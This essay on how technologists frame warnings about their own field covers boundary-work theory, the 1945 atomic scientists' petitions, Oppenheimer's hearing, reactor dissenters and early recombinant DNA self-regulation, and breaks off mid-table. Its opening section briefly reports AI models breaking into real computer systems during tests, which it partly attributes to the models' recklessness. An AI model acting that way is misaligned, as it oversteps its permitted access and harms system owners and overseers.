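# How technologists frame warnings about their own field, and how audiences respond

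## What is an insider warning, and what is boundary-work?

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and gave his reasons on the social platform X. He had spent three years at Anthropic and, before that, at its rival OpenAI, and he wrote that both firms were "gambling with our lives". Huamani (2026) reported in *Gambling with our lives* that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Senator Bernie Sanders, who was about to introduce a bill to pause AI development, agreed with the warning and treated it as credible because it came from "the very people building this technology". Sceptics see the same insider status as a reason for doubt, because AI companies have at times advertised the dangers of their own products, and saying that a machine might end humanity also makes it sound impressive. Coxon evidently expected this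 objection, since he denied that his post was a "marketing stunt".

An *insider warning* is a public statement by someone who works in a field, or recently did, that the field's work is dangerous. Physicists gave such warnings about the bomb, biologists about genetic engineering and computer scientists about computing, long before anyone at an AI company did. The term is wider than whistleblowing, in which an employee discloses hidden evidence of wrongdoing, because an insider warning may disclose nothing. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) summarizes Coxon's argument that the safety work at both companies is real but inadequate to the pressure it operates under, and that private companies should not decide alone whether to build such systems. KSL's *Gambling with our lives*, by CNN's reporters, points out that the worry is as old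 as Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI over it. An outsider could have made the same argument, and Coxon mostly added his standing as someone who had worked inside the industry.

Every warning also has a *frame*, which is the choice of what to present as the problem, its cause, who is responsible and what people should do. The same events can be framed in several ways. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into real computer systems three times, during tests that should not have been connected to the internet. The company first described these as failures of operations more than of alignment, which is the problem of getting an AI system's behaviour to match what people want. In September, after a fourth case was found, it gave more weight to the models' own biased reasoning and recklessness. Artem Dinaburg, chief research scientist at the cybersecurity company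 Trail of Bits, told Hall, in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, that the incidents so far "have generally been security incidents". If the fault lies in operations, the remedy is to seal the tests properly. If it lies in how the models reason, their training has to change. If it is a matter of security, the work belongs to people who already defend networks.

A warner speaks to colleagues, employers, the public and policymakers, who want different things. Colleagues can check the technical claims and want them to be exact. They also care whether the warner has fairly represented those who stayed. Evan Hubinger, an alignment science lead at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon, but KSL reported that he soon added that, according to the company's own risk report, present AI has little chance of gaining that sort of power. An employer has to keep its staff,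 customers and investors, and would rather hear the warning privately. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public when Coxon posted. Most of the public cannot check the claims and has to judge the speaker instead. They may suspect that he isn't saying what he believes, which psychologists call reporting bias, or that his background has given him a one-sided view of the facts, which they call knowledge bias. Policymakers need something they can put in a bill and a witness who will remain credible under hostile questioning.

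These demands conflict. The qualifications that satisfy a colleague weaken the message for a voter, and a proposal specific enough for a senator will seem political to some colleagues. A speaker can adjust the warning for a seminar or a committee room, but a post on X goes to all four audiences at once.

### Gieryn's account of boundary-work

Sociologists have long studied how scientists present themselves to outsiders. The concept most relevant to insider warnings is boundary-work, which comes from Thomas Gieryn of Indiana University. Philosophers had long looked for a property that separates science from everything else. Karl Popper proposed falsifiability, meaning that evidence could refute a theory, and the sociologist Robert Merton pointed to norms such as disinterestedness and organised scepticism. By the early 1980s many scholars thought the search had failed. In *Boundary-Work and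 the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, Gieryn (1983) observed that people still draw the line every day. Schools teach chemistry but not alchemy, and the National Science Foundation funds some physicists but no psychics. Because jobs and money depend on where the line falls, Gieryn asked how scientists try to put it where they want it.

His answer was *boundary-work*, which he defined as scientists' "attribution of selected characteristics to the institution of science" (its practitioners, methods, stock of knowledge, values or organisation) to build a social boundary that marks some other intellectual activity as non-science. "Selected" is the most important word, because science has many characteristics, some of them in tension with others, and the speaker chooses which to present.

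Gieryn names three occasions on which members of a profession are likely to do boundary-work, and works through a case of each. When they want to expand their authority into territory that another profession holds, they sharpen the contrast with that rival. When they want to monopolise authority and resources, they define competitors within the field as outsiders, with labels such as "pseudo", "deviant" or "amateur". When they want to protect their autonomy, they blame people outside the profession for the bad consequences of their work.

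The expansionist is John Tyndall (1820–1893), who followed Michael Faraday at the Royal Institution in London and gave public lectures there. Victorian Britain offered men of science few posts and poor facilities, and Tyndall faced two obstacles. One was the churches' authority over explanations of nature and over what universities taught. The country held public prayers when cholera broke out in 1866 and when the Prince of Wales had typhoid in 1871, and clergymen pointed to the prince's recovery as evidence that prayer worked. Tyndall encouraged a test in which the nation would pray for the patients of one hospital and somebody would compare the death rates before and after, but nobody ran it. The other obstacle was the engineers. Many Britons believed that self-taught craftsmen had produced the steam engine and the telegraph without help from science, which left little reason to pay for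 science.

Tyndall described science as practically useful, bound to observable fact, sceptical of every authority except nature, and free of emotion when he argued against the clergy, but as theoretical when he argued against the engineers. He said in Glasgow in 1876 that the brewer had learnt the conditions of success from long experience but never the reasons for it, so he could not explain why his beer went sour. The scientist, in Tyndall's account, looks beyond the facts to causes that nobody can see. Tyndall had used science's usefulness to prove its worth to churchmen, but he now treated usefulness as a low motive. He argued that the mechanic wanted money while the investigator wanted knowledge, and that demanding practical results of the investigator was like asking for the practical value of Homer's *Iliad*.

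Gieryn gives two reasons for the switch. If science was justified by its use to industry, then industrialists could fund it and recover the cost in profits, as Gladstone often argued while he was prime minister. And Oxford and Cambridge, which educated the governing class, were more interested in a discipline of the mind than in a way to make money. Tyndall therefore described science as empirical or theoretical, and as useful or valuable apart from its uses, depending on whom he was arguing with. Gieryn does not think Tyndall was dishonest, because science really is all of these things. Its internal tensions, which Gieryn calls strains, make several descriptions available, and the speaker's interests guide the choice among them.

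How much Tyndall achieved this way is harder to say. Gieryn observes that public money for civil research had reached £2 million by 1914, or 3.6 per cent of all civil spending, but that was two decades after Tyndall's death, and much else had happened in between. He clearly lost one dispute. From 1866 he advised the Board of Trade on how to light Britain's lighthouses, but the officials preferred the engineers' advice, and he resigned in protest in 1882.

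Gieryn's example of excluding rivals is the dispute over phrenology in early nineteenth-century Edinburgh. Phrenologists held that the brain has a separate organ for each mental faculty, and that an organ's power depends on its size, which they judged from the bumps on the skull. Their most vocal Scottish advocate, George Combe, had a popular reputation as a legitimate scientist until at least 1820. The anatomists of the city's medical school and their allies said that his religious and political ambitions had corrupted his judgement and that his theory was too vague to test. When experiments by the philosopher William Hamilton contradicted the phrenologists' claim that the cerebellum controls sexual activity and is larger in men, Combe answered that phrenology was an "estimative" science rather than an exact one. The two sides also disagreed about who should judge the theory. Hamilton challenged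 Combe to name a single practical anatomist who would stake his reputation on phrenology. Combe replied that most of the experts had already declared their contempt for it, and told his audiences to observe nature for themselves.

The anatomists won their dispute with Combe. Edinburgh University refused to give him its chair of Logic, the School of Arts closed its lecture halls to phrenologists, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science would not let him form a section. Yet physiological psychologists adopted some ideas they found useful from Franz Joseph Gall, the founder of phrenology, while still excluding Combe.

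The last case concerns blame. In 1982 officials in the Reagan administration feared that American research was strengthening the Soviet Union, and the Department of Defense blocked about 150 of the 626 papers due at an optical engineering meeting in San Diego. That September, a National Academy of Sciences panel issued a report that distinguished a "core" of basic university research from the technology that others make from it. The panel concluded that this core accounted for a very small part of what reached the Soviet military, and that the rest came through equipment purchases, espionage and illegal trade. It therefore argued that university research should stay free of restrictions. But it also told legislators that American technological leadership depended on that same research, and that "security by accomplishment", which meant among other things better resources for scientists, had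 more to offer than secrecy. The panel thus presented basic science as far removed from weapons when it argued against controls, but as quite close to them when it argued for funding.

Gieryn returned to the idea in his book *Cultural Boundaries of Science* (1999), where he compared boundary-work to map-making. In what he calls a credibility contest, each side offers the public a map that places itself inside science and its opponents outside it. People who cannot repeat the experiments use these maps to decide whom to trust.

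### What follows for a warner and for the field

In all the 1983 cases, scientists speak up for science, or for their own version of it. An insider who issues a warning accuses science, so the theory needs some extension to cover insider warnings.

Insider warners are credible because they belong to the field they are warning about. "I helped to build this" persuades listeners only if they think people in the field know what they are talking about, yet the warner is telling them that the field cannot be trusted with its own work. If the accusation is too sweeping, the audience has no reason to trust anyone trained in the field, including the warner. An obvious solution is to draw a boundary within the field between knowledge and whatever has corrupted it, perhaps commerce, military control or a race between rivals. Tyndall's contrast between the man who wants knowledge and the man who wants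 money could be used almost unchanged to draw this boundary. One would therefore expect warners to accuse companies, generals and competitors more often than research itself. Coxon's complaint about two companies racing each other fits, but a single famous case is weak evidence, and earlier warnings by physicists and biologists are a better test.

A warner also has to expand their claim to authority, because knowing how to train a model is different from knowing whether a society can live with it. A researcher who tells governments what to do enters territory that politicians, lawyers and economists regard as theirs. This exposes the warner to the criticism Combe faced, when his opponents argued that a man with a mission to reform religion and politics had stopped being a scientist. If Tyndall is any guide, warners will also describe their field differently to different audiences, putting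 more stress on evidence and open questions with colleagues and more on their closeness to the danger with the public. A warner who gave every audience the same account, even where it did him harm, would count against the theory.

Members of the field can expel the warner by saying that he is an amateur, that he is too junior to know, or that he has become a believer in something. CNN's reporters, who had no stake in the matter, called Coxon "relatively junior", and an opponent could use that to discredit him. Expulsion gets harder when senior people side with the warner. According to KSL, Coxon's post gained attention after Hubinger, who outranked him and still worked at Anthropic, said that he was correct.

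Members of the field can also take over the warning. They agree that the danger is grave and argue that they should be the ones to deal with it, with more resources and less interference. The 1982 panel similarly answered fears about Soviet weapons by arguing for better-supported science. Anthropic's reply to Coxon was somewhat similar. A spokesperson said that the company had always been open about "unprecedented risks" and that it builds models with "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". The company thus used an accusation against it to support its credentials. A field can also expel someone whose ideas are then taken over, as Combe found when other people kept the usable part of phrenology.

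Neighbouring professions also have an interest in the outcome. When Dinaburg classes the AI break-ins as security incidents, he is also saying whose expertise applies to them. This is an example of expansion, the first of Gieryn's occasions for boundary-work. It is a mild one, because Dinaburg also told Hall that alignment looks much harder to work on than what he does, and he declined to predict the future. Nidhi Aggarwal of HackerOne, another security company, conceded that 10,000 AI agents working together would be a different sort of adversary from the human ones her profession is used to.

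### The certainty trough

Boundary-work concerns how insiders present what they know, which is separate from how certain they are. In *The Certainty Trough*, MacKenzie (1998), a sociologist of technology who had earlier studied nuclear missile guidance, proposed that uncertainty about a technology varies with distance from the place where knowledge about it is produced. Uncertainty is fairly high among the producers, who remember the failed tests and awkward adjustments. It is lowest, forming the trough, among people one step away, who are committed to the technology and use or manage it but did not make it. It is highest among people who are alienated from the institutions behind the technology or committed to a rival technology. MacKenzie called the common assumption that people who know a technology intimately trust it most, while the ignorant fear it, an oversimplification.

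If AI follows this pattern, doubt inside the companies is ordinary and need not come from a grudge or a publicity plan. Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) quotes Aidan Clark, OpenAI's vice-president of research, who posted a few hours before Coxon did that he was asking himself for the first time whether things were moving too fast. "I'm honestly not sure," he wrote. Under the same pattern, we would expect the firmest assurances to come from executives, investors and enthusiastic customers, so listeners who assume that confident speakers are close to the work would trust the wrong people.

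The certainty trough is harder to apply to AI, however, because it is a claim about doubt, and alarm cannot be inferred directly from doubt. In the missile case, people doubted whether the weapon would land where its makers said it would. A researcher who warns of extinction fears that the technology will do far more than its makers intend, and may feel quite certain about part of that. Coxon expressed little doubt that AI systems would keep getting more capable, but he doubted whether anyone was preparing responsibly for the result.

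Myanna Lahsen, who observed and interviewed climate modellers and the atmospheric scientists around them, found producers and users hard to tell apart, partly because several sites contribute to building such models. She also disputed the assumption that producers are always the best judges of accuracy, because the modellers were sometimes less able than some users to identify the shortcomings of their own models. The same could easily be true at an AI company. Coxon worked on pretraining, the first main stage of building a model, in which it learns general patterns from a great mass of data. He is certainly a producer, but that work gives him no special knowledge of how a finished model behaves on somebody else's network. A security tester who has never trained a model may know more about that. The trough is a reason to take insiders' doubts seriously, but not to defer to insiders.

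### What the analysis cannot decide

Boundary-work analysis describes how people win credibility, and Gieryn mostly doesn't address whether they deserve it. He writes that it is for the public and its legislators to debate whether the 1982 panel gave good advice on national security. Similarly, phrenology was wrong, but we couldn't establish that by studying the Edinburgh anatomists' professional reasons for keeping Combe out.

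For the same reason, finding an interest behind a researcher's warning or a company's reassurance does not refute it. Gieryn rejects the charge of "bad faith" against Tyndall, the anatomists and the panel. He argues that anyone who treats what scientists say about science as an illusion concocted for gain has to assume that the public is very gullible and scientists are very cynical.

The theory is also loose when applied to warnings, because interests are easy to find afterwards. A researcher who stresses how powerful AI is helps to sell it, one who stresses how little anybody understands it makes a case for funding more research, and one who resigns becomes famous. If every possible statement serves some interest, pointing to the interest does not help to tell the statements apart. The theory works better for comparing how the same speaker responds to different opponents over time. Tyndall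 suits this kind of comparison because he left decades of lectures and essays against two opponents, whereas most AI researchers who have given warnings have left a few posts and an interview.

Whether AI is dangerous in the way Coxon says depends on what the systems do, and the record of an actual break-in is better evidence of that than the standing of anyone who interprets it. But his warning is largely about systems that did not yet exist when he gave it. Records of past incidents are limited evidence for such a forecast, so most listeners, with nothing better to go on, judge the person making it.

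## How did nuclear physicists warn about the bomb and reactors?

Like Coxon, the scientists who built the atomic bomb gave warnings that few listeners could check, because they were describing weapons and wars that did not exist yet. Their forecasts are now old enough to compare with what happened. They warned first in secret, in the summer of 1945, and then in public. In 1954 J. Robert Oppenheimer, the most famous of them, lost his security clearance, partly over advice he had given. From 1969, people who worked on radiation and reactors gave a second set of warnings.

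### The secret warnings of 1945

By June 1945 Germany had surrendered, and many scientists on the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb, had lost their reason for joining. At the project's Chicago laboratory, the physicist James Franck chaired a committee of seven on the bomb's political consequences. In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) wrote that the project's scientists "do not presume to speak authoritatively" on policy. They claimed a duty to speak anyway, because they were a small group of citizens who knew of a grave danger of which the rest of mankind was unaware.

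The committee argued by elimination. Secrecy could not protect the United States for more than a few years, because physicists elsewhere knew the basic facts. Cornering the world's uranium would also fail, since a country as large as the Soviet Union almost certainly had some. A bigger stockpile would give little safety, because atomic weapons favour whoever strikes first and American industry was concentrated in a few large cities. That left an international agreement or scattering the cities. An agreement needed trust, which a surprise attack on Japan might destroy, so the committee proposed showing the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. If an agreement looked hopeless, the committee saw even more reason to delay using the bomb, "quite independently of any humanitarian considerations", because rivals would start racing in earnest once they knew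 that it worked.

The committee framed its warning in terms of national security and predicted that other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. The chemist Harold Urey, who had run the project's uranium-separation work at Columbia University, told Time, "We were never so sorry in our lives that we were so right."

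Leo Szilard, another member of the committee, framed his warning in moral terms. He had conceived the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and drafted the letter in which Einstein urged Roosevelt to act on atomic energy, so he bore much of the responsibility for the bomb. His first draft of a petition to President Truman, quoted in Mitchell's *The First Nuclear Protest*, called atomic bombs "a means for the ruthless annihilation of cities" and asked Truman not to use them in the present phase of the war. In a cover letter of 4 July 1945, Szilard told colleagues that the petition rested on "purely moral considerations". He thought it had only a small chance of changing anything, but he wanted scientists' objections on record. He reminded his colleagues that many of them blamed ordinary Germans for failing to protest, though Germans would have taken a much greater risk by doing so.

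Szilard softened the wording of his petition after colleagues objected. The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), conceded that atomic attacks might be "an effective method of warfare". It asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had seen detailed surrender terms and refused them. It also added the arms-race argument to the moral one.

The number of signers depends on which petition one counts, and the petitions did not all ask for the same thing. A published transcription lists 70 people, including Szilard, under the final Chicago text. Howard Gest, who signed at the project's site in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, later went through the archive. In *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*, he counted 67 signers on the final Chicago text, 18 on a version dated 13 July, and at least 67 on an Oak Ridge text that asked for a demonstration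 first, for a total of about 152 people.

### How the chain of command handled them

The government had already provided a channel for scientific opinion. Its Interim Committee, which advised on the bomb, had a Scientific Panel of four project leaders (Arthur Compton, Ernest Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the head of the Los Alamos laboratory). According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, officials set up the panel partly to appease discontented scientists. In the two-page *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945), the panel reported that opinion among fellow scientists was divided, but that it saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". After giving this military advice, the panel added that scientists had "no claim to special competence" in political, social and military problems.

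Oppenheimer took the same position at Los Alamos. The physicist Edward Teller considered circulating Szilard's petition there. In an interview quoted in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016), he recalled Oppenheimer telling him that scientists had "no business to meddle" in such politics. Teller said he was ashamed of having listened. He may have remembered himself too favorably, since Gest cites a historian who found signs that Teller agreed with Oppenheimer at the time.

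Compton also ordered a poll of the Chicago scientists. Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, reported 150 ballots, from about two-thirds of the academic staff he polled:

| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in the most effective military way | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Demonstrate it in the United States before Japanese observers, then offer a chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
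| Demonstrate it publicly but withhold military use | 16 | 11% |
| Keep it secret and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

Colonel Kenneth Nichols, one of the project's senior officers, added the first two rows and later wrote that 61 per cent favoured using the bomb on Japan in a military setting. In 1960 *U.S. News and World Report* added the second and third rows and found 72 per cent for a demonstration. Both sums are correct, but both include the 69 people in the second row, because "a military demonstration in Japan" could mean an attack or a warning and nobody had asked them which they meant.

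The petition travelled slowly. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, insisted on official channels, and Szilard reluctantly handed the petition to Compton on 19 July. Compton sent it to Nichols, who forwarded it to Groves on 25 July. It reached the office of Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, on 1 August, and his assistant put it in a secret file. Gest found no sign that Truman ever saw it. According to a 1946 War Department memorandum that Gest reprints, nobody sent the petition on because the proper authorities had settled the question and the scientists had had an adequate chance to speak through the Scientific Panel.

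The Franck Report was little more successful. On 1 June, ten days before Franck's group finished it, the Interim Committee had recommended using the bomb without warning. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017) leaves it uncertain whether Stimson read the group's report. Eugene Rabinowitch, who was the report's main drafter, compared the experience to facing a soundproof wall.

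Officials also treated the dissenters as a security matter. The Interim Committee's agenda for 31 May included the problem of "undesirable scientists" (Burr, 2005, *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*). On the day Szilard wrote his cover letter, Groves (1945), hoping for evidence of a leak, asked Churchill's science adviser, Lord Cherwell, what Szilard had told him in 1943. Cherwell replied that Szilard's security had been "good to the point of brusqueness". The Army kept the petition classified until 1958. An officer explained to Szilard that readers might otherwise infer dissension within the project.

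The strategic and moral warnings went to much the same officials within about six weeks, after those officials had already decided, and both ended up in the same archive folder. The timing and the channel explain the failure well enough, so the episode is very weak evidence about which frame worked better.

### The public campaign

After Hiroshima, the scientists could speak to the public. Manhattan Project veterans formed the Federation of Atomic Scientists, and its first chairman, William Higinbotham, soon opened a wider Federation of American Scientists to people who had never worked on the bomb. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Revisiting One World or None* (2007), some members resisted because they feared diluting the "special cachet" of project experience. They understood that their insider standing was their main asset.

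The Federation's first book, *One World or None* (1946), cost a dollar and sold 100,000 copies. Einstein, Bohr, Oppenheimer, Szilard and Urey contributed. It argued that there was no secret of the bomb to keep, that no defence would be adequate, and that only international control could prevent a disastrous arms race.

The campaign used fear on purpose, as Boyer (1998) documents in *Fallout*. Urey opened his January 1946 *Collier's* article, "I'm a Frightened Man", with "I write this to frighten you." Higinbotham told readers of the *New York Times Magazine* that in any future crisis they would know their house might vanish in the next second. The office manager of the Chicago scientists' group advised a speaker to "scare them a little, and incidentally give them some scientific background". *Reader's Digest* published an imaginary attack on New York that left 389,101 people dead or missing.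 One of its editors asked for Oppenheimer's help with a similar piece, and wanted it to be as sensational as possible within facts "which are true or which could be true".

Bohr disliked this approach and wanted more emphasis on what cooperation could achieve. The critic Lewis Mumford said in 1946 that the louder the scientists shouted, the less anyone heard. David Lilienthal, who chaired the new Atomic Energy Commission, complained in 1947 that the public had been living on horror stories for two years and that frightened people could not think. Boyer points out that Lilienthal had an interest too, because his job included promoting atomic energy.

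The campaign's clearest success was domestic. The Army favoured the May-Johnson bill, which would have put atomic research under heavy secrecy. Time described a parade of scientists objecting to it before congressional committees. They supported a rival bill from Senator Brien McMahon, which became the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and gave control to a civilian commission. To help the McMahon bill, Rabinowitch asked the Army to declassify the Franck Report. *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)* (Wellerstein, 2012) shows that the censors cut political sentences as well as technical ones. Wellerstein later made out one line under the heavy ink, which expressed a fear that other nations would regard America as "a nascent Germany".

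Civilian control also suited the scientists professionally. Urey told Time that men were going where they could work "with less heckling" and without passing armed guards. They were protecting their autonomy, which is the third of Gieryn's occasions for boundary-work. This interest may explain why so many scientists argued for civilian control, though it doesn't make their case a bad one. Their victory was partial. The Act kept strict secrecy over atomic information, and Boyer says it created only "the appearance of civilian control".

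The scientists did not achieve international control. The United States took a plan to the United Nations in June 1946, but the Soviet Union would not accept it and the talks stalled. Congress could grant the scientists' first goal by itself, but international control needed Stalin's consent, which American public opinion could not secure. By 1947 many of the activists were exhausted and going back to their laboratories.

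### Did the fear turn into support for more weapons?

Boyer, who had studied the period in *By the Bomb's Early Light* (1985), thinks the campaign backfired. He argues that the scientists taught Americans to fear the bomb, and that when relations with Moscow collapsed, this fear led people to conclude that having more and bigger bombs than anyone else would keep them safe. The public overwhelmingly backed Truman's January 1950 decision to develop the hydrogen bomb. Boyer's best evidence comes from Rabinowitch, who wrote in January 1951 that the campaign had left the public "half-educated", because people had learnt how destructive the bomb was but not that negotiation was the solution.

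Rabinowitch's admission is valuable evidence because he helped to lead the campaign. But he was writing during the Korean War, when people around him were calling for atomic strikes, and he could not know what the public would have thought if the scientists had been calmer. Americans were frightened before the scientists organised. The Nation's *Atom Bomb* (1945), dated 18 August, already called the bomb "unquestionably the most frightening" revolution in science, and used "One World or None" as its headline. Truman's decision came four months after he announced the Soviet test, which would have alarmed people who had never read *Collier's*. Boyer acknowledges such causes but still says the arms race was "rooted in" the terror the scientists cultivated. That seems too strong a claim about the race itself. The Soviet government had started its bomb programme during the war without any public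 campaign to frighten its citizens, and Franck's committee had predicted a race before the American public knew there was a bomb.

Boyer's own book contains a counterexample to his thesis, a case in which fear helped arms control. In the 1950s scientists warned that fallout from weapons tests was contaminating milk and children's teeth, and he credits the resulting alarm with a "crucial role" in the 1963 treaty that ended American, Soviet and British tests above ground. One difference is that the fallout campaign named a particular harm and a remedy that three governments could adopt with little trust in one another, while the campaign of 1946 asked for something close to a new world order. Both cases fit a weaker version of Boyer's thesis, that fear makes people want protection and they will take whichever form is on offer. Historians cannot test the effect of fear in 1946 as modern experiments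 do, by frightening one group and comparing it with a group left alone.

### Oppenheimer's hearing

In 1945 Oppenheimer told Teller that politics was not a scientist's business, and in 1954 a government board judged Oppenheimer by much the same rule.

In October 1949 Oppenheimer chaired the Atomic Energy Commission's senior advisory committee when it opposed a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb. The committee cited technical doubts, but most of its members, including him, also wrote that such a bomb might become a weapon of genocide. In July 1953 he took his doubts about the arms race to the public. His *Atomic Weapons and American Policy*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argues that America's twenty-thousandth bomb would not, in any deep strategic sense, offset the Soviet Union's two-thousandth. That December the government suspended his security clearance.

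A board of three heard Oppenheimer's case in April and May 1954. Much of it concerned his communist friends before the war and the lies he had told security officers in 1943, but the charges also included his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. The board found him loyal and discreet with secrets, but recommended by two to one against restoring his clearance. The majority complained that he might have gone beyond his role as a scientific adviser to press convictions that did not necessarily reflect technical judgement.

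The sociologist Charles Thorpe, in a 2002 paper, treats the hearing as a dispute over what an expert may give an opinion about. In his reading, the state wanted technical advice from Oppenheimer and took his moral and strategic judgement as a sign that he was unreliable. The state did not apply this standard evenly. Teller and others had pressed for the hydrogen bomb on strategic grounds, and no board examined their clearances for it. Nobody had objected in 1945 when the Scientific Panel endorsed military use. Teller also went beyond technical advice when he testified that he would prefer to see the country's vital interests "in hands which I understand better, and therefore trust more".

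The boundary-work reading can be overstated, though. In the final decision, the Atomic Energy Commission voted four to one to revoke Oppenheimer's security clearance, citing his character and associations, and said it was not punishing his opinions on the hydrogen bomb. That claim is open to doubt, but he had lied in the past, and he would have been much harder to remove with a cleaner record. In 2022 the US Department of Energy vacated the decision because the process had been unfair.

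### Dissent over radiation and reactors

John Gofman, a physician and chemist who had worked on plutonium during the war, and his colleague Arthur Tamplin studied the health effects of radiation at the Livermore weapons laboratory with funding from the Commission. Federal rules allowed the public an average dose of 0.17 rad a year (the rad is a unit of absorbed radiation) from sources other than medicine and nature. In October 1969, Gofman and Tamplin calculated that if every American actually received that dose, it would cause about 16,000 extra cancers a year, and they soon raised the figure to 32,000 deaths. They assumed that harm is proportional to dose, with no safe level, and they wanted the limit cut at least tenfold.

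The Commission answered that nobody was receiving close to the permitted dose and that the estimates extrapolated too far from evidence at high doses. Gofman and Tamplin replied that the industry could easily give up an allowance it did not need. Tamplin lost most of his staff, and Gofman lost the funding for his cancer research and left Livermore in 1973. Both regarded their losses as punishment.

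Gofman and Tamplin estimated that radiation would cause 32,000 cancer deaths a year if the population received the permitted dose. In 1972 a National Academy of Sciences committee put the figure between 3,000 and 15,000, most likely about 6,000, and judged the limit needlessly high. So Gofman and Tamplin had probably overstated the risk several times over, but they were right that the limit was too high. The Atomic Energy Commission itself had proposed much tighter limits on reactor emissions in 1971. A vaguer warning would have been safer for the two scientists, but it would have given the Academy less to check. But a specific figure was also easy to repeat without mentioning that it assumed the population received the permitted dose.

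In February 1976, Dale Bridenbaugh, Richard Hubbard and Gregory Minor resigned together as managers in General Electric's nuclear division in California, saying that nuclear power was too dangerous to continue. They testified to Congress within weeks and campaigned for Proposition 15, a state ballot measure to restrict reactors.

By giving up good careers, the three engineers offered testimony against interest, meaning a statement that goes against the speaker's own interests, and this made it hard to accuse them of insincerity. It answered the concern about reporting bias but not the one about knowledge bias, because a sincere engineer can still be wrong. Their opponents pointed out that the three had ties to the Creative Initiative Foundation, a spiritual movement whose members backed Proposition 15, and suggested that belief had distorted their engineering judgment. Combe's critics had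 said much the same about phrenology. Californians rejected the measure by about two to one in June 1976, although the state legislature had just passed milder restrictions, including a bar on new reactors until the government approved a way to dispose of their waste.

### The limits of four cases

These episodes are a poor sample because they were chosen for their fame. People remember the Franck Report largely because the arms race it predicted happened. *One World or None* also predicted that world government would become necessary and, as the Federation's retrospective admits, did not foresee the Cold War's division into two camps, but few people cite the book for that. The famous episodes also leave out colleagues who stayed silent. The CERN Courier remarks that few people at Los Alamos questioned whether to continue work on the bomb, even with Germany close to defeat. The Chicago poll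 is unusual in recording the views of people who never wrote a memorandum, and only 19 of its 150 voters wanted to rule out military use in that war.

The choice of cases also makes physicists look less effective than they were. The Arms Control Association's *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too* agrees that the early efforts failed, but credits American and Soviet scientists with later helping to limit nuclear tests and missile defences. Some successful critics were not insiders. In *Adventures in Nuclear Arms Control PART1*, von Hippel (2021) recounts how he and his colleagues, mostly working from outside government, defeated the Commission's plan for an economy running on plutonium. He is describing his own victory, but his account is still a reason not to assume that a warning must come from an insider to succeed.

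The cases are too few, and differ too much in audience, remedy and political climate, to show how much the frame or the speaker mattered. They are better evidence of what can happen to a warning, such as an official filing it unread or an agency deciding that the expert is speaking outside his field. AI researchers who name the atomic scientists as their forerunners are relying on the same few cases.

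## How did biologists warn about genetic engineering?

The biologists who began to worry about genetic engineering in the 1970s warned their own colleagues first. They ran the laboratories where the risky experiments would happen and could decline to do them, whereas the atomic scientists could only advise officials, who were free to ignore them.

### From a conference letter to federal rules

By 1973 biologists could cut DNA out of one organism, join it to DNA from another and put the result into bacteria, which copied it whenever they divided. They call such hybrids recombinant DNA. That June, a majority of the participants at a New Hampshire conference where this work was discussed voted to alert the National Academy of Sciences. The conference's co-chairs, Singer and Soll (1973), wrote to the academy's president that researchers might eventually create "new kinds of viruses with biological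 activity of unpredictable nature". They said that some of the hybrid molecules were "potentially hazardous" to laboratory workers and the public, and asked for a committee to study the problem. But one colleague told Maxine Singer that "potentially hazardous" seemed a bit strong when nobody had any way of knowing.

The academy turned to Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist. In 1971 he had planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, the standard laboratory bacterium, but he postponed the experiment after another biologist objected. Berg and ten colleagues published their answer to the academy, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, in *Science* in July 1974. The signers included James Watson, co-discoverer of DNA's structure, and Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had helped to invent the new method.

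The signers asked scientists everywhere to voluntarily put off two types of experiment, an approach later borrowed in open letters on AI. The first type would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The second would link DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The signers worried because strains of *E. coli* live in the human gut and exchange genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease. They admitted that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the pause would hold back some worthwhile research. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers'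 Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, many scientists protested, but all observed the pause.

The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, with about 150 scientists and a few lawyers and journalists. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, reported that most of the work should resume under safeguards, and that the strength of the containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible:

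| Estimated risk | Example | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | DNA from bacterial species that do not normally exchange genes | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that makes aerosols |
| Moderate | DNA from animal viruses or warm-blooded animals | Gloves, negative air pressure, host bacteria that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
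| High | Organisms that might cause severe disease or ecological damage | Air locks, showers on leaving, treated waste, rigorously tested host bacteria |
| Too high for now | DNA from highly dangerous microbes, toxin genes | Defer the experiment |

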